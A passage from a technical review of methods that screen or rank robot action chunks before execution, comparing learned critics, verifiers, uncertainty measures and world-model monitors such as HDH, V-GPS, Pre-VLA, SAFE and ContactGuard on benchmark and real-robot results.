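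This is a Monte Carlo critic because it is trained on episode outcomes, and it minimises binary cross-entropy. For each training batch, the method samples episodes at random, then one decision from each. Failed episodes tend to be longer, so they would dominate the batches if decisions were sampled uniformly.

The scorer is far smaller than the policy it evaluates, whose language backbone has about two billion parameters. It reuses image features from the frozen policy, reduced to 128 small patches from two camera views, and adds the arm's state. Each of the eight commands attends first to the other commands and then to the image patches, and the scorer averages the results into a single score. This version, HDM, has 481,000 trainable parameters. HDH adds a summary of up to three earlier decisions, which brings the total to 845,000. The scorer does not take the instruction as input, so each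 task needs its own copy.

The policy, a fine-tuned π0.5, generates the two candidates from different random noise. Hsieh and colleagues compared HDH's choice with a random choice between the same two chunks. Random choice is a good control because it gives the same distribution of executed actions as a single sample, so any gain over it must come from the ranking.

Over four tasks from LIBERO-10, with 600 episodes for each method, the success rates were:

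| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 78.8% |
| Random choice between two chunks | 77.5% |
| HDM, current scene only | 80.3% |
| HDH, with history | 82.3% |

HDH's gain of 3.5 points over the policy is weak evidence by itself, at about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent. Since the policy and the coin toss are statistically equivalent, pooling them gives 1,200 episodes with 78.2% success and raises HDH's lead to about two standard errors. Two large OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-6-Astra, also chose between the candidates and did no better than HDH, although GPT-5 was tested on only 60 episodes.

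The improvement was much larger on a real Franka arm. Average success over three tasks rose from 44.7% to 67.3%, with 50 trials per task for each method. Success rose from 64% to 94% for placing a soft toy on a plate, and from 32% to 56% for putting a strawberry in a small closet and shutting the door. It rose from 38% to 52% for taking a cube out of a drawer, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.23). The pooled improvement over all three tasks would be very unlikely by chance alone (*p* = 0.00012). The real-robot comparison did not include the coin-toss control, but in principle that control should match the policy alone.

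The gain may be larger partly because the policy had more room to improve. If a fraction *p* of its chunks is good and the two samples are independent, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. A perfect ranker would therefore raise the share of good chunks from 50% to 75% at *p* = 0.5, but only from 90% to 99% at *p* = 0.9. In practice, the two samples are often good or bad together because they come from the same policy and the same scene.

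### Learning a critic from demonstrations

HDH needs episodes from the policy it will judge. V-GPS avoids this by training its critic on existing datasets of human demonstrations, and the same critic can then be used with several policies. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) combined two such datasets, of about 45,000 and 130,000 episodes, and rewarded only the last three steps of each demonstration.

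The critic learns by bootstrapping to predict discounted future reward, which in this data mostly reflects how close the robot is to finishing. Demonstrations contain few examples of what happens after a bad action, so an ordinary critic may assign values that are far too high to actions absent from its training data. Nakamoto and colleagues therefore used Cal-QL, a training method that lowers the values of actions outside the dataset and keeps the values of actions inside it from falling.

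At run time V-GPS samples several actions and chooses one with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is the critic's score for the action. The temperature *β* controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. For two actions scoring 0.6 and 0.5, a *β* of 1 gives the better one a probability of 52%, and a *β* of 0.1 gives it 73%. As *β* approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring action approaches 100%.

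On a real WidowX arm, the critic raised the average success rate of the Octo-small-1.5 policy over six tasks from 24% to 44%. The clearest example was a task in which the policy tended to drop a mushroom too early. The critic gave higher scores to actions that kept the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth, and success rose from 35% to 70%.

In SIMPLER, a simulator built to match real-robot results, the same critic raised the average success rates of all five policies tested, though often by only a few points and not on every task. Octo-small's success rate at putting a spoon on a towel, for example, fell from 52% to 46%. The critic doesn't learn that a collision is worse than a pause, because its training treats every demonstration as a success.

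### Using the distance from an expert's action

Demonstrations can also supply comparisons between actions. At each recorded moment, the dataset contains the action that a human operator chose, and any two other actions can be ranked by how close they are to it, with the closer one counted as better. RoboMonkey and RoVer both rely on this rule, which takes almost no computation.

For RoboMonkey, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) sampled actions from a policy at each recorded moment, reduced them to a few distinct ones and compared them in pairs. The closer action, by root mean squared error over its components, won each comparison. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model learned from 20 million such pairs. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that action *a* beats action *b* is

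*P*(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)))),

where *R* is the learned score. An extra term makes the gap between two scores reflect the difference in their distances from the expert's action.

At run time, RoboMonkey samples a handful of actions and settles the gripper command by majority vote. It then draws more candidates from a Gaussian fitted to the sampled arm movements and executes the highest-scoring one. In SIMPLER, its average success rate was 47.5%, nine points above the OpenVLA policy alone. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of trials and OpenVLA in 35%, with 40 trials each. After further training on LIBERO-Long, success rose from 49.8% to 56.5%.

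*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made its comparisons by slightly disturbing the expert's action, then generating one variant nearer to the expert's action and one farther away. The model also learns to predict the direction toward the expert's action, so at run time the system can create new candidates along that direction instead of at random. Only 40 million of the model's 200 million parameters needed training.

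On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that sets up to five tasks in a row, RoVer raised the average number of tasks completed in a row for three policies, from 3.19 to 3.33, from 3.61 to 3.84 and from 4.01 to 4.12. These are each policy's best results across the settings tried, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. On a real robot, success rose from 72.9% to 88.6% across 70 trials, mostly because the robot handled objects in new positions better.

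For the third CALVIN policy, which produces action chunks, RoVer scored only the first command of each chunk, and the rest ran unchecked. Dai and colleagues say this mismatch is why more candidates did not consistently help that policy. It would be a serious gap in a safety screen, because a chunk that starts well can still close the gripper too early.

Distance from an expert's action is a poor guide to danger. If the expert's hand passes two centimetres to the left of a glass, the rule ranks an action one centimetre further left the same as one a centimetre closer to the glass, because both are equally far from the expert's. It would also penalize a safe route around the other side of the glass. Dai and colleagues list expert proximity among the method's limitations because it is only a proxy for an action's quality.

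### Matching the chunk to the instruction

A robot can move smoothly and still do the wrong thing, such as putting a plastic container in the oven when told to put it in a drawer. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this kind of error with CoVer-VLA in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*. They trained its verifier on successful demonstrations, without failures or comparisons.

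The method is contrastive learning. One part of the network turns the camera image and the instruction into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for the chunk together with the preceding commands. Training takes a large batch of recorded examples and raises the similarity *s*<sub>*ii*</sub> between each instruction and its own actions relative to the similarity *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> with everybody else's:

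loss<sub>*i*</sub> = −log( exp(*s*<sub>*ii*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*ij*</sub>) ).

A matching loss term runs in the other direction, from actions to instructions. With 32,768 examples in a batch, the network sees tens of thousands of wrong pairings for each chunk. Most of them come from different scenes or tasks, so the network probably learns more about reaching for the wrong object than about missing the right one by a centimetre.

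Before the robot starts, a language model rewrites the user's instruction in several ways. The policy then proposes five chunks for each of eight wordings. The verifier picks the wording with the best average score, then the best-scoring chunk for that wording. The final score is the average of the scores from three separately trained networks.

Kwok and colleagues tested CoVer-VLA with deliberately awkward instructions. In SIMPLER, the policy π0 succeeded 41.5% of the time on familiar tasks and 29.7% on unfamiliar ones, and adding the verifier raised these rates by 16 and 31 points. Using a random rewording without the verifier barely changed them (42.3% and 28.7%). On PolaRiS, a harder benchmark, the verifier raised π0.5's success rate from 3.8% to 13.1%. In two real-robot tasks, success rates with CoVer-VLA were 30 and 60 points higher than with a policy trained on reworded instructions.

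The score measures how well a movement matches the instruction. It could prevent the oven accident, which happens because the robot misunderstands the instruction. It offers no protection when a dangerous movement matches the instruction, as when a robot told to hand over a knife does so blade first.

### Picking the top score out of many

Every learned score contains some error, and choosing the highest score favours candidates that the scorer overrates. If all the candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high on average by 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two candidates and by 1.77 with sixteen. This does no harm if the system only needs to choose among the candidates, since they are equally good. But if the system also compares the winner's score with a fixed threshold, a threshold set on single candidates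 will be too lenient.

Rare, large scoring errors are worse. Suppose 1% of the policy's candidates are dangerous chunks that the scorer mistakes for excellent ones. A robot that executes one unranked sample runs a dangerous chunk in 1% of its decisions. If it instead executes the highest-scoring of several candidates, the rate rises to about 2% with two candidates and about 15% with sixteen, again assuming the candidates are independent. Sampling more candidates therefore makes the robot less safe, even while its average success goes up.

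Published curves that show steady improvement with more candidates do not rule this out. For RoboMonkey, Kwok and colleagues found that the error of the best action fell by 59.3% with 10,000 samples from OpenVLA, but an oracle that knew the expert's action picked the best one. With such an oracle, picking from just over 100 completely random actions also beat the policy's own first choice. The corresponding curves for CoVer-VLA also rely on an oracle.

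Tests with learned scorers have had mixed results. Dai and colleagues increased the number of candidates for two policies that produce one action at a time, and performance generally rose, which is evidence against serious exploitation of the scorer in the range they tried. But when Kwok and colleagues combined V-GPS with OpenVLA, the combination did worse than OpenVLA alone, both in SIMPLER and on the real arm (30% versus 35%).

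Neither of their results is conclusive. On the real arm, the difference is two trials out of 40. In simulation, OpenVLA alone scored about 38% on four tasks. Nakamoto and colleagues had measured 5% for it on the same tasks and found a small benefit from V-GPS, so the two teams' set-ups must have differed. In the later CoVer-VLA experiments, RoboMonkey's own verifier also chose badly under reworded instructions, which suggests that scorers are least reliable in the unfamiliar conditions where extra candidates seem most attractive.

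Existing systems limit the problem in several ways. V-GPS penalises unfamiliar actions during training and can use *β* to make its choice depend less strictly on the scores. RoboMonkey and RoVer keep new candidates close to what the policy proposed, and CoVer-VLA averages three networks so that their individual errors partly cancel. HDH compares only two candidates, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open the question of larger sets.

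Better ranking may still prevent some accidents as a side effect. In one SIMPLER task, the robot has to lift an eggplant over a wall into a basket, and OpenVLA often hit the wall. RoboMonkey raised OpenVLA's success on this task by 19 points, and V-GPS raised Octo-small's from 49% to 84%. Hitting the wall usually ruined the attempt, so a scorer trained for success or for closeness to an expert would probably give lower scores to actions that led to a collision.

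## Estimating safety confidence from the scene and the proposed actions

A screen has to judge a chunk before the robot executes it, whereas Pre-VLA's formula labels chunks after execution. The screen has only the camera images, the robot's state, the instruction, the proposed commands and whatever the policy computed while producing them. Some scorers use this information to predict what the robot would see next, then judge the prediction. Pre-VLA's network and several simpler methods compute a score directly from the information.

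### Pre-VLA's network

Sun and colleagues built the network on an improved version of WorldVLA, a large pretrained model that processes text, images and robot actions together.

1. Tokenisers convert the instruction, the camera image, the robot's state and the five proposed commands into discrete codes, called tokens, and join them into one sequence.
2. WorldVLA, the backbone, turns each token into a vector of numbers. Its layers mix information between tokens, so the vector for a gripper command can also reflect where the cup stands. The backbone is frozen, which means that training never changes it.
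3. The network averages the vectors of the text, image, state and action tokens separately.
4. It joins the four averages end to end into one long vector, *z*.
5. Two small heads, each a short stack of trainable layers, read *z*. One outputs the safety confidence, and the other predicts the chunk's advantage.

The average for input type *m* is

*z*<sub>*m*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *M*<sub>*m,j*</sub> *h*<sub>*j*</sub> / (Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *M*<sub>*m,j*</sub> + *ε*),

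where *h*<sub>*j*</sub> is the vector for token *j*, and *M*<sub>*m,j*</sub> is 1 if the token belongs to that type and 0 otherwise. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero when an input is missing. Separate averages guarantee the commands a fixed share of *z*. In a single average over the whole sequence, the image tokens would probably drown them out.

Training adjusts only the heads and uses a loss that gives extra weight to difficult chunks. The screen had a false pass rate of 2% and a false reject rate of 4.9% on 100,459 test chunks.

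### What averaging may lose

A chunk that moves the gripper forward and then closes it can contain the same commands as one that closes the gripper first and then pushes it into the cup. Averaging ignores order, so the network could not tell these chunks apart if it averaged the raw commands. The backbone's vectors also carry some information about each token's position and neighbours, so their average probably preserves part of the order. How much it preserves depends on the frozen backbone, which was trained to generate actions and images, not to detect collisions.

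Averaging also dilutes brief events and small objects. If each command takes seven tokens, a chunk of five commands has 35. A gripper that opens too early at one step directly changes only one token, whose vector makes up 1/35 of the action average. A glass beside the robot's elbow may cover only a few image tokens, and the image average does not record which ones.

The network also returns one number for the whole chunk, so it cannot show which command is dangerous. If the output identified the fifth command as dangerous, the system could execute the first four and then take a new observation.

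Other designs keep more of this detail. HDH combines each command with information from particular image patches before averaging, and Safe-Guard is trained on labels for individual commands. Sun and colleagues compared different training losses and thresholds but did not replace the averaging, so the effect of averaging on Pre-VLA's errors is unknown.

The evidence of dilution is clearer over whole episodes. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the entropy of OpenVLA's output predicts task failure. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the 256 possible values of each command component. On LIBERO-10, average entropy over whole episodes had an AUROC of 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Many failed episodes had low entropy most of the time and a short spike near the start of the failure.

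Using the single highest value did even worse, because successful episodes also contain harmless spikes. A better method averaged entropy over short windows, used the highest average, and gave more weight to moments when the commands kept changing direction. The same trade-off may apply within a chunk, but averaging over five commands dilutes a spike much less than averaging over hundreds of steps.

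### Testing whether the score depends on the candidate

A scorer can predict failures well without using the proposed commands, because some scenes are much harder than others. Suppose half of all scenes are easy, with 5% of chunks invalid, and half are hard, with 45% invalid. A score based only on whether the scene is hard would have an AUROC of 77% for separating invalid chunks from valid ones. But every chunk proposed in the same scene would get the same score, so the score could not be used to choose between them.

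An engineer can test whether a safety score depends on the proposed actions by keeping the scene fixed and swapping the candidate chunk, as Shan and colleagues did with Safe-Guard. A stricter test is to execute several chunks from the same saved state and count how often the score ranks a valid chunk above an invalid one. If ties count as half, a score that ignores the candidate gets 50%.

The closed-loop version is the comparison with random choice that Hsieh and colleagues used for HDH. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, ran this comparison with ten candidates per decision from π0. Their action score estimates how far each candidate lies from what an expert would do. It reads the candidate's commands and the internal features that the policy computed while generating them, and it learns from demonstrations alone. On LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks, the results over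 300 episodes per method were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 56% |
| Random choice | 57% |
| Average of all ten candidates | 66% |
| Candidate with the best action score | 73% |

The 16-point gain over random choice is about four standard errors if the episodes are independent, so the score distinguishes between candidates. Like other scores based on distance from an expert, it can penalise a safe detour.

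SentryVLA also has a state score, which measures how far the policy's internal features are from those seen in normal episodes. The state score was better than the action score at predicting which episodes would fail, with an AUROC of 92.2% against 88.4%. However, it describes the situation and is not used to choose a chunk. A high AUROC for predicting episode failure is therefore a poor guide to whether a score can rank candidate chunks.

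Pre-VLA also beat random choice, raising average success from 30.8% to 37.6% over 10,000 episodes in each of four LIBERO suites. This suggests that at least one of Pre-VLA's heads responds to the candidate chunk, because otherwise rejecting a chunk and drawing another would amount to random choice. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the confidence score and how much from the advantage score, which determines the choice when all five samples fail.

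### SAFE: features inside the policy

A policy already computes a detailed internal description of the scene, and the detector in *SAFE* reads it instead of running a second large model. It takes the vectors from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into commands, and combines them into one vector *e* per decision. In the simpler of its two versions, a small network *g* maps each vector to a number, and the failure score adds up the results so far:

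*s*<sub>*t*</sub> = *σ*(*g*(*e*<sub>1</sub>)) + … + *σ*(*g*(*e*<sub>*t*</sub>)).

The function *σ* keeps each term between 0 and 1. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps. Both versions take less than a millisecond per decision.

SAFE learns from successful and failed episodes of several tasks, labeled only by final outcome. For a real Franka arm, the data consisted of 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, three of which were set aside for testing. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, the simpler version of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 78.0%, against 73.9% for the best alternative. On unfamiliar tasks with the Franka arm, no method exceeded 64%, possibly because the failures there were more varied.

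In the simulated tests, the evaluation cut all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest. Failed LIBERO episodes always run until the time limit, so without the cut, a detector that merely counted steps would look perfect.

Later comparisons by competing teams were less favourable. When Lyu and colleagues retested this version with π0 on unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC was 92.9% on LIBERO-Object but 50.9% on LIBERO-Spatial, which is close to chance. Their own combined score was only 58.1% on LIBERO-Spatial, so that suite seems difficult for this type of detector.

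SAFE's score mostly reflects the situation. Its input can change with the candidate chunk, because π0's features come from the same computation that generates the chunk. But every chunk in an episode gets the same label, so training never compares a good and a bad chunk from the same scene. The score is also a running total, most of which may come from earlier decisions, and a harmless new chunk cannot lower it.

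### VLAConf: familiarity with success

Failed episodes are expensive to collect on a real robot. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids the need for them by measuring how closely a situation resembles those in successful demonstrations. It takes as input the frozen policy's representation of the image and instruction, the robot's state, and the number of steps so far. The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift.

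The measure of familiarity comes from a coin-flip network. For every step in the demonstrations, the method draws a random list of +1s and −1s and trains the network to predict it. If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorise its list. If similar situations occur *n* times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, in which the random signs largely cancel. For a list of length *d* and a prediction *v*, the expected size of the prediction is

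average of ‖*v*‖<sup>2</sup> / *d* = 1/*n*.

A situation that occurs 100 times therefore scores about 0.01, and one that occurs once scores 1. In practice, the network also generalises between similar situations. VLAConf takes the mean or maximum of the scores so far, then converts it into a probability of success using a two-parameter curve fitted to a small set of labelled successes and failures.

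With π0.5 on three LIBERO suites, VLAConf's AUROC for detecting failures was 87.6%. A simple classifier trained on the labelled episodes, using the same kind of policy features, reached 73.1%. Part of VLAConf's lead may come from the step number. Its main tests during execution scored episodes at the halfway point. If this was half of each episode's own length, the step number alone would be enough to detect some failures, because failed episodes usually last longer.

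VLAConf scores the situation without taking the proposed chunk as input, so two candidates in the same scene always get the same score. The score can still help decide when to stop or ask for help. In 300 episodes on LIBERO-Goal, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7% when an expert policy briefly took over in the 10% of episodes that VLAConf rated riskiest. Random handovers in 9% of episodes gave 89.7%. However, Huang, Gu and colleagues selected the risky episodes from complete recordings, so a live system might choose less well.

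Familiarity can be misleading when conditions change. Under altered lighting and instructions, VLAConf sometimes assigned very high confidence to episodes that failed, even after its probability curve was refitted to the new conditions.

### ActProbe: the commands and the previous plan

Some policies run on a remote server that returns only commands, so their internal features are out of reach. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, compute two numbers from the chunks alone. The first measures disagreement between consecutive plans. With a prediction horizon *H* and an execution horizon *K*, the old and new chunks both contain commands for the next *H* − *K* steps. The disagreement is the mean squared difference over this overlap:

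TCE = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>old</sup> − *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>new</sup>‖<sup>2</sup> / ((*H* − *K*) *D*),

where *D* is the number of components in a command. The value rises if, for example, the old chunk would have closed the gripper at a step where the new one keeps it open. If the robot executes the whole chunk before replanning, there is no overlap to compare.

The second number is the size of the chunk, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared components. Unusually large commands often precede a failure. A network with about 24,000 parameters combines the two numbers with the time step, a representation of the task description and a memory of earlier chunks. It learns from whole episodes labelled only as successes or failures.

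After the first quarter of an episode, ActProbe's average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 73.8% across four combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 64.8% for the simpler version of SAFE. Some of this performance depended on the task description. On coffee-making tasks, ActProbe scored 82.3% with the correct description, 62.8% when trained without one, and 40.0% with a description from a different category.

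After training only in simulation, ActProbe correctly classified 11 of 24 attempts on a real humanoid robot. SAFE correctly classified 5. Both scored below the average of 12 expected from random guessing.

ActProbe's score depends on the candidate, since chunks differ in size and in how much they disagree with the old plan. But it receives no images, so with the same history it gives a closing gripper the same score however far away the cup is. Using ActProbe to rank candidates could also be harmful. If someone moves the cup, the robot needs a new plan, but ActProbe would tend to rank the chunk that keeps to the old one higher.

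### SafeContract: fixed limits

Limits on position and speed are easier to understand and need no failure data. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) describes SafeContract, a tool that stores a permitted range for each joint and a maximum change between consecutive commands. It corrects chunks instead of rejecting them, by moving any command outside the range to the nearest permitted value, reducing changes that are too large, and then checking the range again.

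SafeContract takes its limits from successful demonstrations and sets the ranges with conformal prediction, a way to set thresholds from held-out examples. The speed limit for each joint is the 99th percentile of its changes in the demonstrations, so the expert's movements exceed it about 1% of the time. On a robot with 14 joints, up to 14% of the expert's time steps could break at least one speed limit, so a single violation is weak evidence that something is wrong.

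Gupta tested the tool in simulation with three imitation-learning policies, including ACT. The number of speed violations predicted task failure poorly, with AUROCs of 41%, 52% and 69%. The frequency of direction changes in the commands predicted it much better, with AUROCs of 79%, 91% and 93%. However, Gupta calculated this frequency over complete episodes, which is too late for a screen to prevent a failure.

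The test measured whether the policy completed its task, while a speed limit mainly reduces the force of an impact, so these figures do not show that speed limits are useless for safety. The limits are applied to each candidate's commands without using information about the scene, so a chunk that slowly pushes the cup off the table passes, and all chunks within the limits count as equally acceptable.

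### Disagreement between repeated samples

If a policy's sampled action chunks for the same scene differ widely, the policy is uncertain, and a system can treat this as a warning. A common way to measure the spread is to sample several chunks and add up the variances of all their components. This requires no failure data, except perhaps to set the warning threshold.

In *SAFE*'s tests, the variance of ten samples had an average AUROC of 70.8% on unfamiliar tasks. With π0 on LIBERO, the variance of the gripper commands scored highest of the methods tested, at 75.2%. Drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST, a variant that outputs tokens, 2.2 times slower.

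The extra samples may not be necessary. Huang, Li and colleagues compared repeated sampling with the overlap between consecutive chunks, using π0.5 on unfamiliar household tasks. When the same kind of small network turned each signal into a score, the overlap gave an AUROC of 70.5% and repeated samples gave 68.2%.

Disagreement is measured across a set of samples, so it describes the situation rather than any single candidate. A system could choose the candidate closest to the middle of the set, but this assumes that the majority is right. If the system instead averages the samples, and half of them pass to the left of a glass and half to the right, the average may go straight through the glass.

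### Why low uncertainty is not safety

Repeated samples can reveal random error but not an error that they all share. Let *a* be a sampled chunk, *ā* the average of the samples and *a*\* a chunk that would work in this scene. Then

average of ‖*a* − *a*\*‖<sup>2</sup> = ‖*ā* − *a*\*‖<sup>2</sup> + average of ‖*a* − *ā*‖<sup>2</sup>.

Disagreement among samples measures only the last term. If ten samples would close the gripper within a millimetre of the same point, but that point is three centimetres short of the cup, the policy appears certain even though every sample misses. The last term is at most 1 mm<sup>2</sup>, while the shared error contributes about 900 mm<sup>2</sup>.

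Shared errors can come from training. If every demonstration used a short cup, the policy may consistently lower the gripper too far over a tall one. A robot can also get stuck. *SAFE* reports that in most of OpenVLA's failed LIBERO-10 episodes, the robot froze or shook around one position. A frozen robot's policy may keep producing the same small commands, in which case both repeated samples and ActProbe's two numbers can look normal.

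High uncertainty can be harmless. A policy that is equally likely to go around a glass on the left or the right produces very different samples, all of which may be safe. Disagreement among samples is still a reasonable cause for caution, but agreement alone is not enough to justify executing a chunk.

### Access, failure data and blind spots

Combining scores can cover some of these gaps. A weighted sum of SentryVLA's two scores predicted failures on LIBERO-Object slightly better than the state score alone, with an AUROC of 93.7% against 92.2%. The system can also use the state score alone to halt the robot when no candidate is likely to be good. In 20 trials at the edge of a real arm's workspace, π0 triggered the robot's protective stop every time. With the state score, the system halted 16 of the trials before that point. All 20 trials led towards a known failure, so they don't measure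 false alarms.

| Scorer | Access needed | Failure data needed | Judges this candidate? | Failures it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-VLA | Images, robot state, instruction and commands | Many chunks labelled by a critic, including invalid ones | Yes | Brief dangers lost in averaging, and hazards the critic overlooks |
| SentryVLA's action score | Policy internals and commands | None | Yes | Harmful actions close to the expert's |
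| SAFE | Policy internals | Failed episodes from several tasks | Mostly the situation | A bad chunk in a scene that looks normal |
| VLAConf | Policy internals and robot state | A small labelled set | No, only the situation | Any danger that comes from the chunk itself |
| ActProbe | Commands and task description | Failed episodes | Partly, without seeing the scene | Smooth, consistent mistakes |
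| Repeated samples | Commands from several samples | None for the score | No, only the situation | Errors that all samples share |
| SafeContract | Commands only | None | Yes, but only against fixed limits | Slow collisions, drops and wrong targets |

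## Predicting the outcome of a chunk before scoring it

A scorer can learn to detect some hazards from the scene and the commands, such as a collision when the arm is commanded to move to a point inside the table. Slips are harder to predict. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup and the next chunk opens the gripper by two millimetres. Whether the cup falls depends on its weight, the smoothness of its surface and the speed of the arm. It may slide a little with each command and drop only near the end of the chunk, although no single command looks wrong.

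A world model predicts what the robot will observe if it executes given actions. A safety screen can use one to predict the scene after a chunk, then score that prediction. This helps because a cup lying on the table is much easier to recognise than a grip that is about to fail.

The world model computes its prediction from the same images and commands that a direct scorer receives, so the prediction adds no information. A direct scorer could in principle learn everything the prediction contains, but it would need many labelled examples of drops to learn that a loosened gripper drops cups. A world model can learn this from unlabelled recordings of moving robots, because the later camera frames show the actual outcome.

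### ContactGuard's check before a grasp

Zheng and colleagues tested this idea on a two-armed robot with three cameras. The robot used the policy ACT to grasp a cup, a box, a pencil and a towel. Their monitor, ContactGuard, works in five steps.

1. **Trigger.** It scans the upcoming commands for the first one that closes the gripper. If there is none, the policy continues unchecked.
2. **Anchor.** It waits until the closing is 15 frames away, or half a second at 30 frames per second.
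3. **Rollout.** An image encoder turns the three most recent frames from each camera into latents, short lists of numbers that summarise what the cameras see. The world model then predicts the next latent from the last three latents and the next command. It repeats this 30 times, feeding each prediction back in, and so reaches half a second after the gripper closes.
4. **Score.** A linear probe turns the last predicted latent into a probability of failure.
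5. **Decision.** If the probability is above a threshold, the robot aborts while the gripper is still open.

The probe is a logistic regression:

*P*(fail) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *z* + *b*))),

where *z* is the predicted latent after standardisation, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. A latent has 384 numbers, so the probe has only 385 parameters. It can therefore learn from about 250 labelled grasp attempts per object.

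The rest of the monitor needs no labels. The encoder, DINOv2-S, is a general-purpose vision network that Zheng and colleagues left unchanged. They trained the world model on recordings of ACT and of people operating the robot by hand. During training, they compared its predictions with the real latents one step ahead and after rollouts of up to 30 steps, because small errors build up when a model runs on its own predictions. They then fitted the probe to predicted latents rather than real images of failed grasps, so it could adjust to the world model's usual errors.

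The live test covered 50 new grasps per object. Whenever ContactGuard would have aborted, the robot paused for five seconds with the gripper open and then executed the rest of the chunk anyway, which showed whether the grasp would have failed.

| Object | Failed grasps caught | Good grasps rejected | AUROC, ContactGuard | AUROC, scene and commands without prediction | AUROC, scene only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
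| Cup | 22 of 25 (88%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 96.0% | 87.5% | 82.9% |
| Box | 22 of 22 (100%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 96.6% | 96.3% | 84.3% |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 (86%) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 93.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Towel | 19 of 25 (76%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 90.4% | 89.8% | 86.2% |

Over all four objects, ContactGuard caught 82 of 94 failures (87%) and rejected 13 of 106 good grasps (12%). The figures for single objects are rough, since catching 22 of 25 failures is compatible with a true rate between about 69% and 97%.

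Prediction clearly improved the ranking of grasps for the cup and the pencil. For the box and the towel, a linear scorer given the current latent and the planned commands did almost as well. Replacing that scorer with a larger network did not close the gap for any object. The world model was also trained on the unlabelled recordings, which the direct scorers did not use, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of prediction and the extra data.

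Older failure detectors did worse when run at the same moment. SAFE's AUROC ranged from 76.3% for the pencil to 89.9% for the box. FAIL-Detect, which is trained only on successes, reached 84.0% on the cup but 28.4% on the box, where it gave successful grasps higher anomaly scores than failed ones.

### Changing the commands and keeping the scene

Zheng and colleagues tested whether ContactGuard responds to the commands, and not only to difficult scenes, by giving it recorded images from successful grasps paired with different commands.

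In the first test, inserting a chunk from a failed attempt at the same object raised the predicted probability of failure in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object, so the score does respond to the commands. Part of the rise may simply reflect a mismatch, since a chunk from another attempt targets a different position and may not fit the arm's current pose.

Shifting the original chunk five frames (a sixth of a second) earlier changed the average score by 0.05 or less. Such a small change may be correct, because a grasp can often succeed even if the gripper closes slightly early. The altered chunks were not executed, so their true outcomes are unknown.

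The last alteration repeats the chunk's first command for the whole second, which leaves the gripper open. The robot then cannot grasp anything, so the monitor should predict near-certain failure. The predicted probability of failure rose by 0.87 on average for one object but by only 0.02 for another. Hovering over a pencil is harmless, but the result shows how unreliable the score can be for commands that a policy would not normally produce.

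ContactGuard runs only before the gripper closes, so it would not check the chunk that loosens the grip on the cup halfway across the table.

### Safe-Guard's imagined frames

WAtcher checks every chunk, including those during transport. Its policy already contains a world model. About 0.2 billion of the policy's one billion parameters generate commands, and the other 0.8 billion form a video expert that predicts future camera frames. Shan and colleagues trained the video expert to imitate Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a much larger video generator.

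Such generators start with random noise and refine it step by step into an image, a process called denoising. WAtcher uses only two steps and a low resolution, so the predicted frames are coarse. To check a candidate, it holds the 16 proposed commands fixed and denoises only the future images. The two parts of the network exchange information in both directions, so the images depend on the commands. WAtcher then decodes the last predicted frame for each camera.

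Safe-Guard, a separate network with 1.7 million parameters, scores the result. It converts its inputs into 114 tokens, which cover the current views, the imagined frames, the robot's state and each command. Every command's token also encodes how far the command lies from the robot's present state. One additional token summarises the whole chunk. A three-layer Transformer mixes the tokens, and the network reads off a risk between 0 and 1 for each command and one for the chunk. The final score is the highest of these:

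*ρ* = max(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>16</sub>, *r*<sub>chunk</sub>).

If 15 commands score 0.02, one that opens the gripper scores 0.9 and the chunk token scores 0.3, the maximum is 0.9. Averaging the 16 commands would give about 0.08. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution that may affect Pre-VLA and shows which command is dangerous. The chunk token is for hazards that build up gradually, such as the slipping cup. Without it, Safe-Guard caught 91.7% of the hazards in the 300-question benchmark instead of 94.3%.

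Taking the maximum also creates 17 opportunities for a false alarm. If each score independently crossed the threshold on 0.5% of safe chunks, the system would reject about 8% of them. The actual false alarm rate is lower because the scores for one chunk are somewhat positively correlated.

In other ablations (tests in which researchers remove one part and retrain), reducing each camera view to a single token lowered Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy by 8.2 points, which suggests that averaging over an image does lose the position of small objects. Removing the robot's state lowered it by 4.9 points. ContactGuard, by contrast, worked better on all four objects without joint positions and efforts. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model learned shortcuts from these extra inputs because it had so little labelled data.

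### Safe-Guard against other detectors

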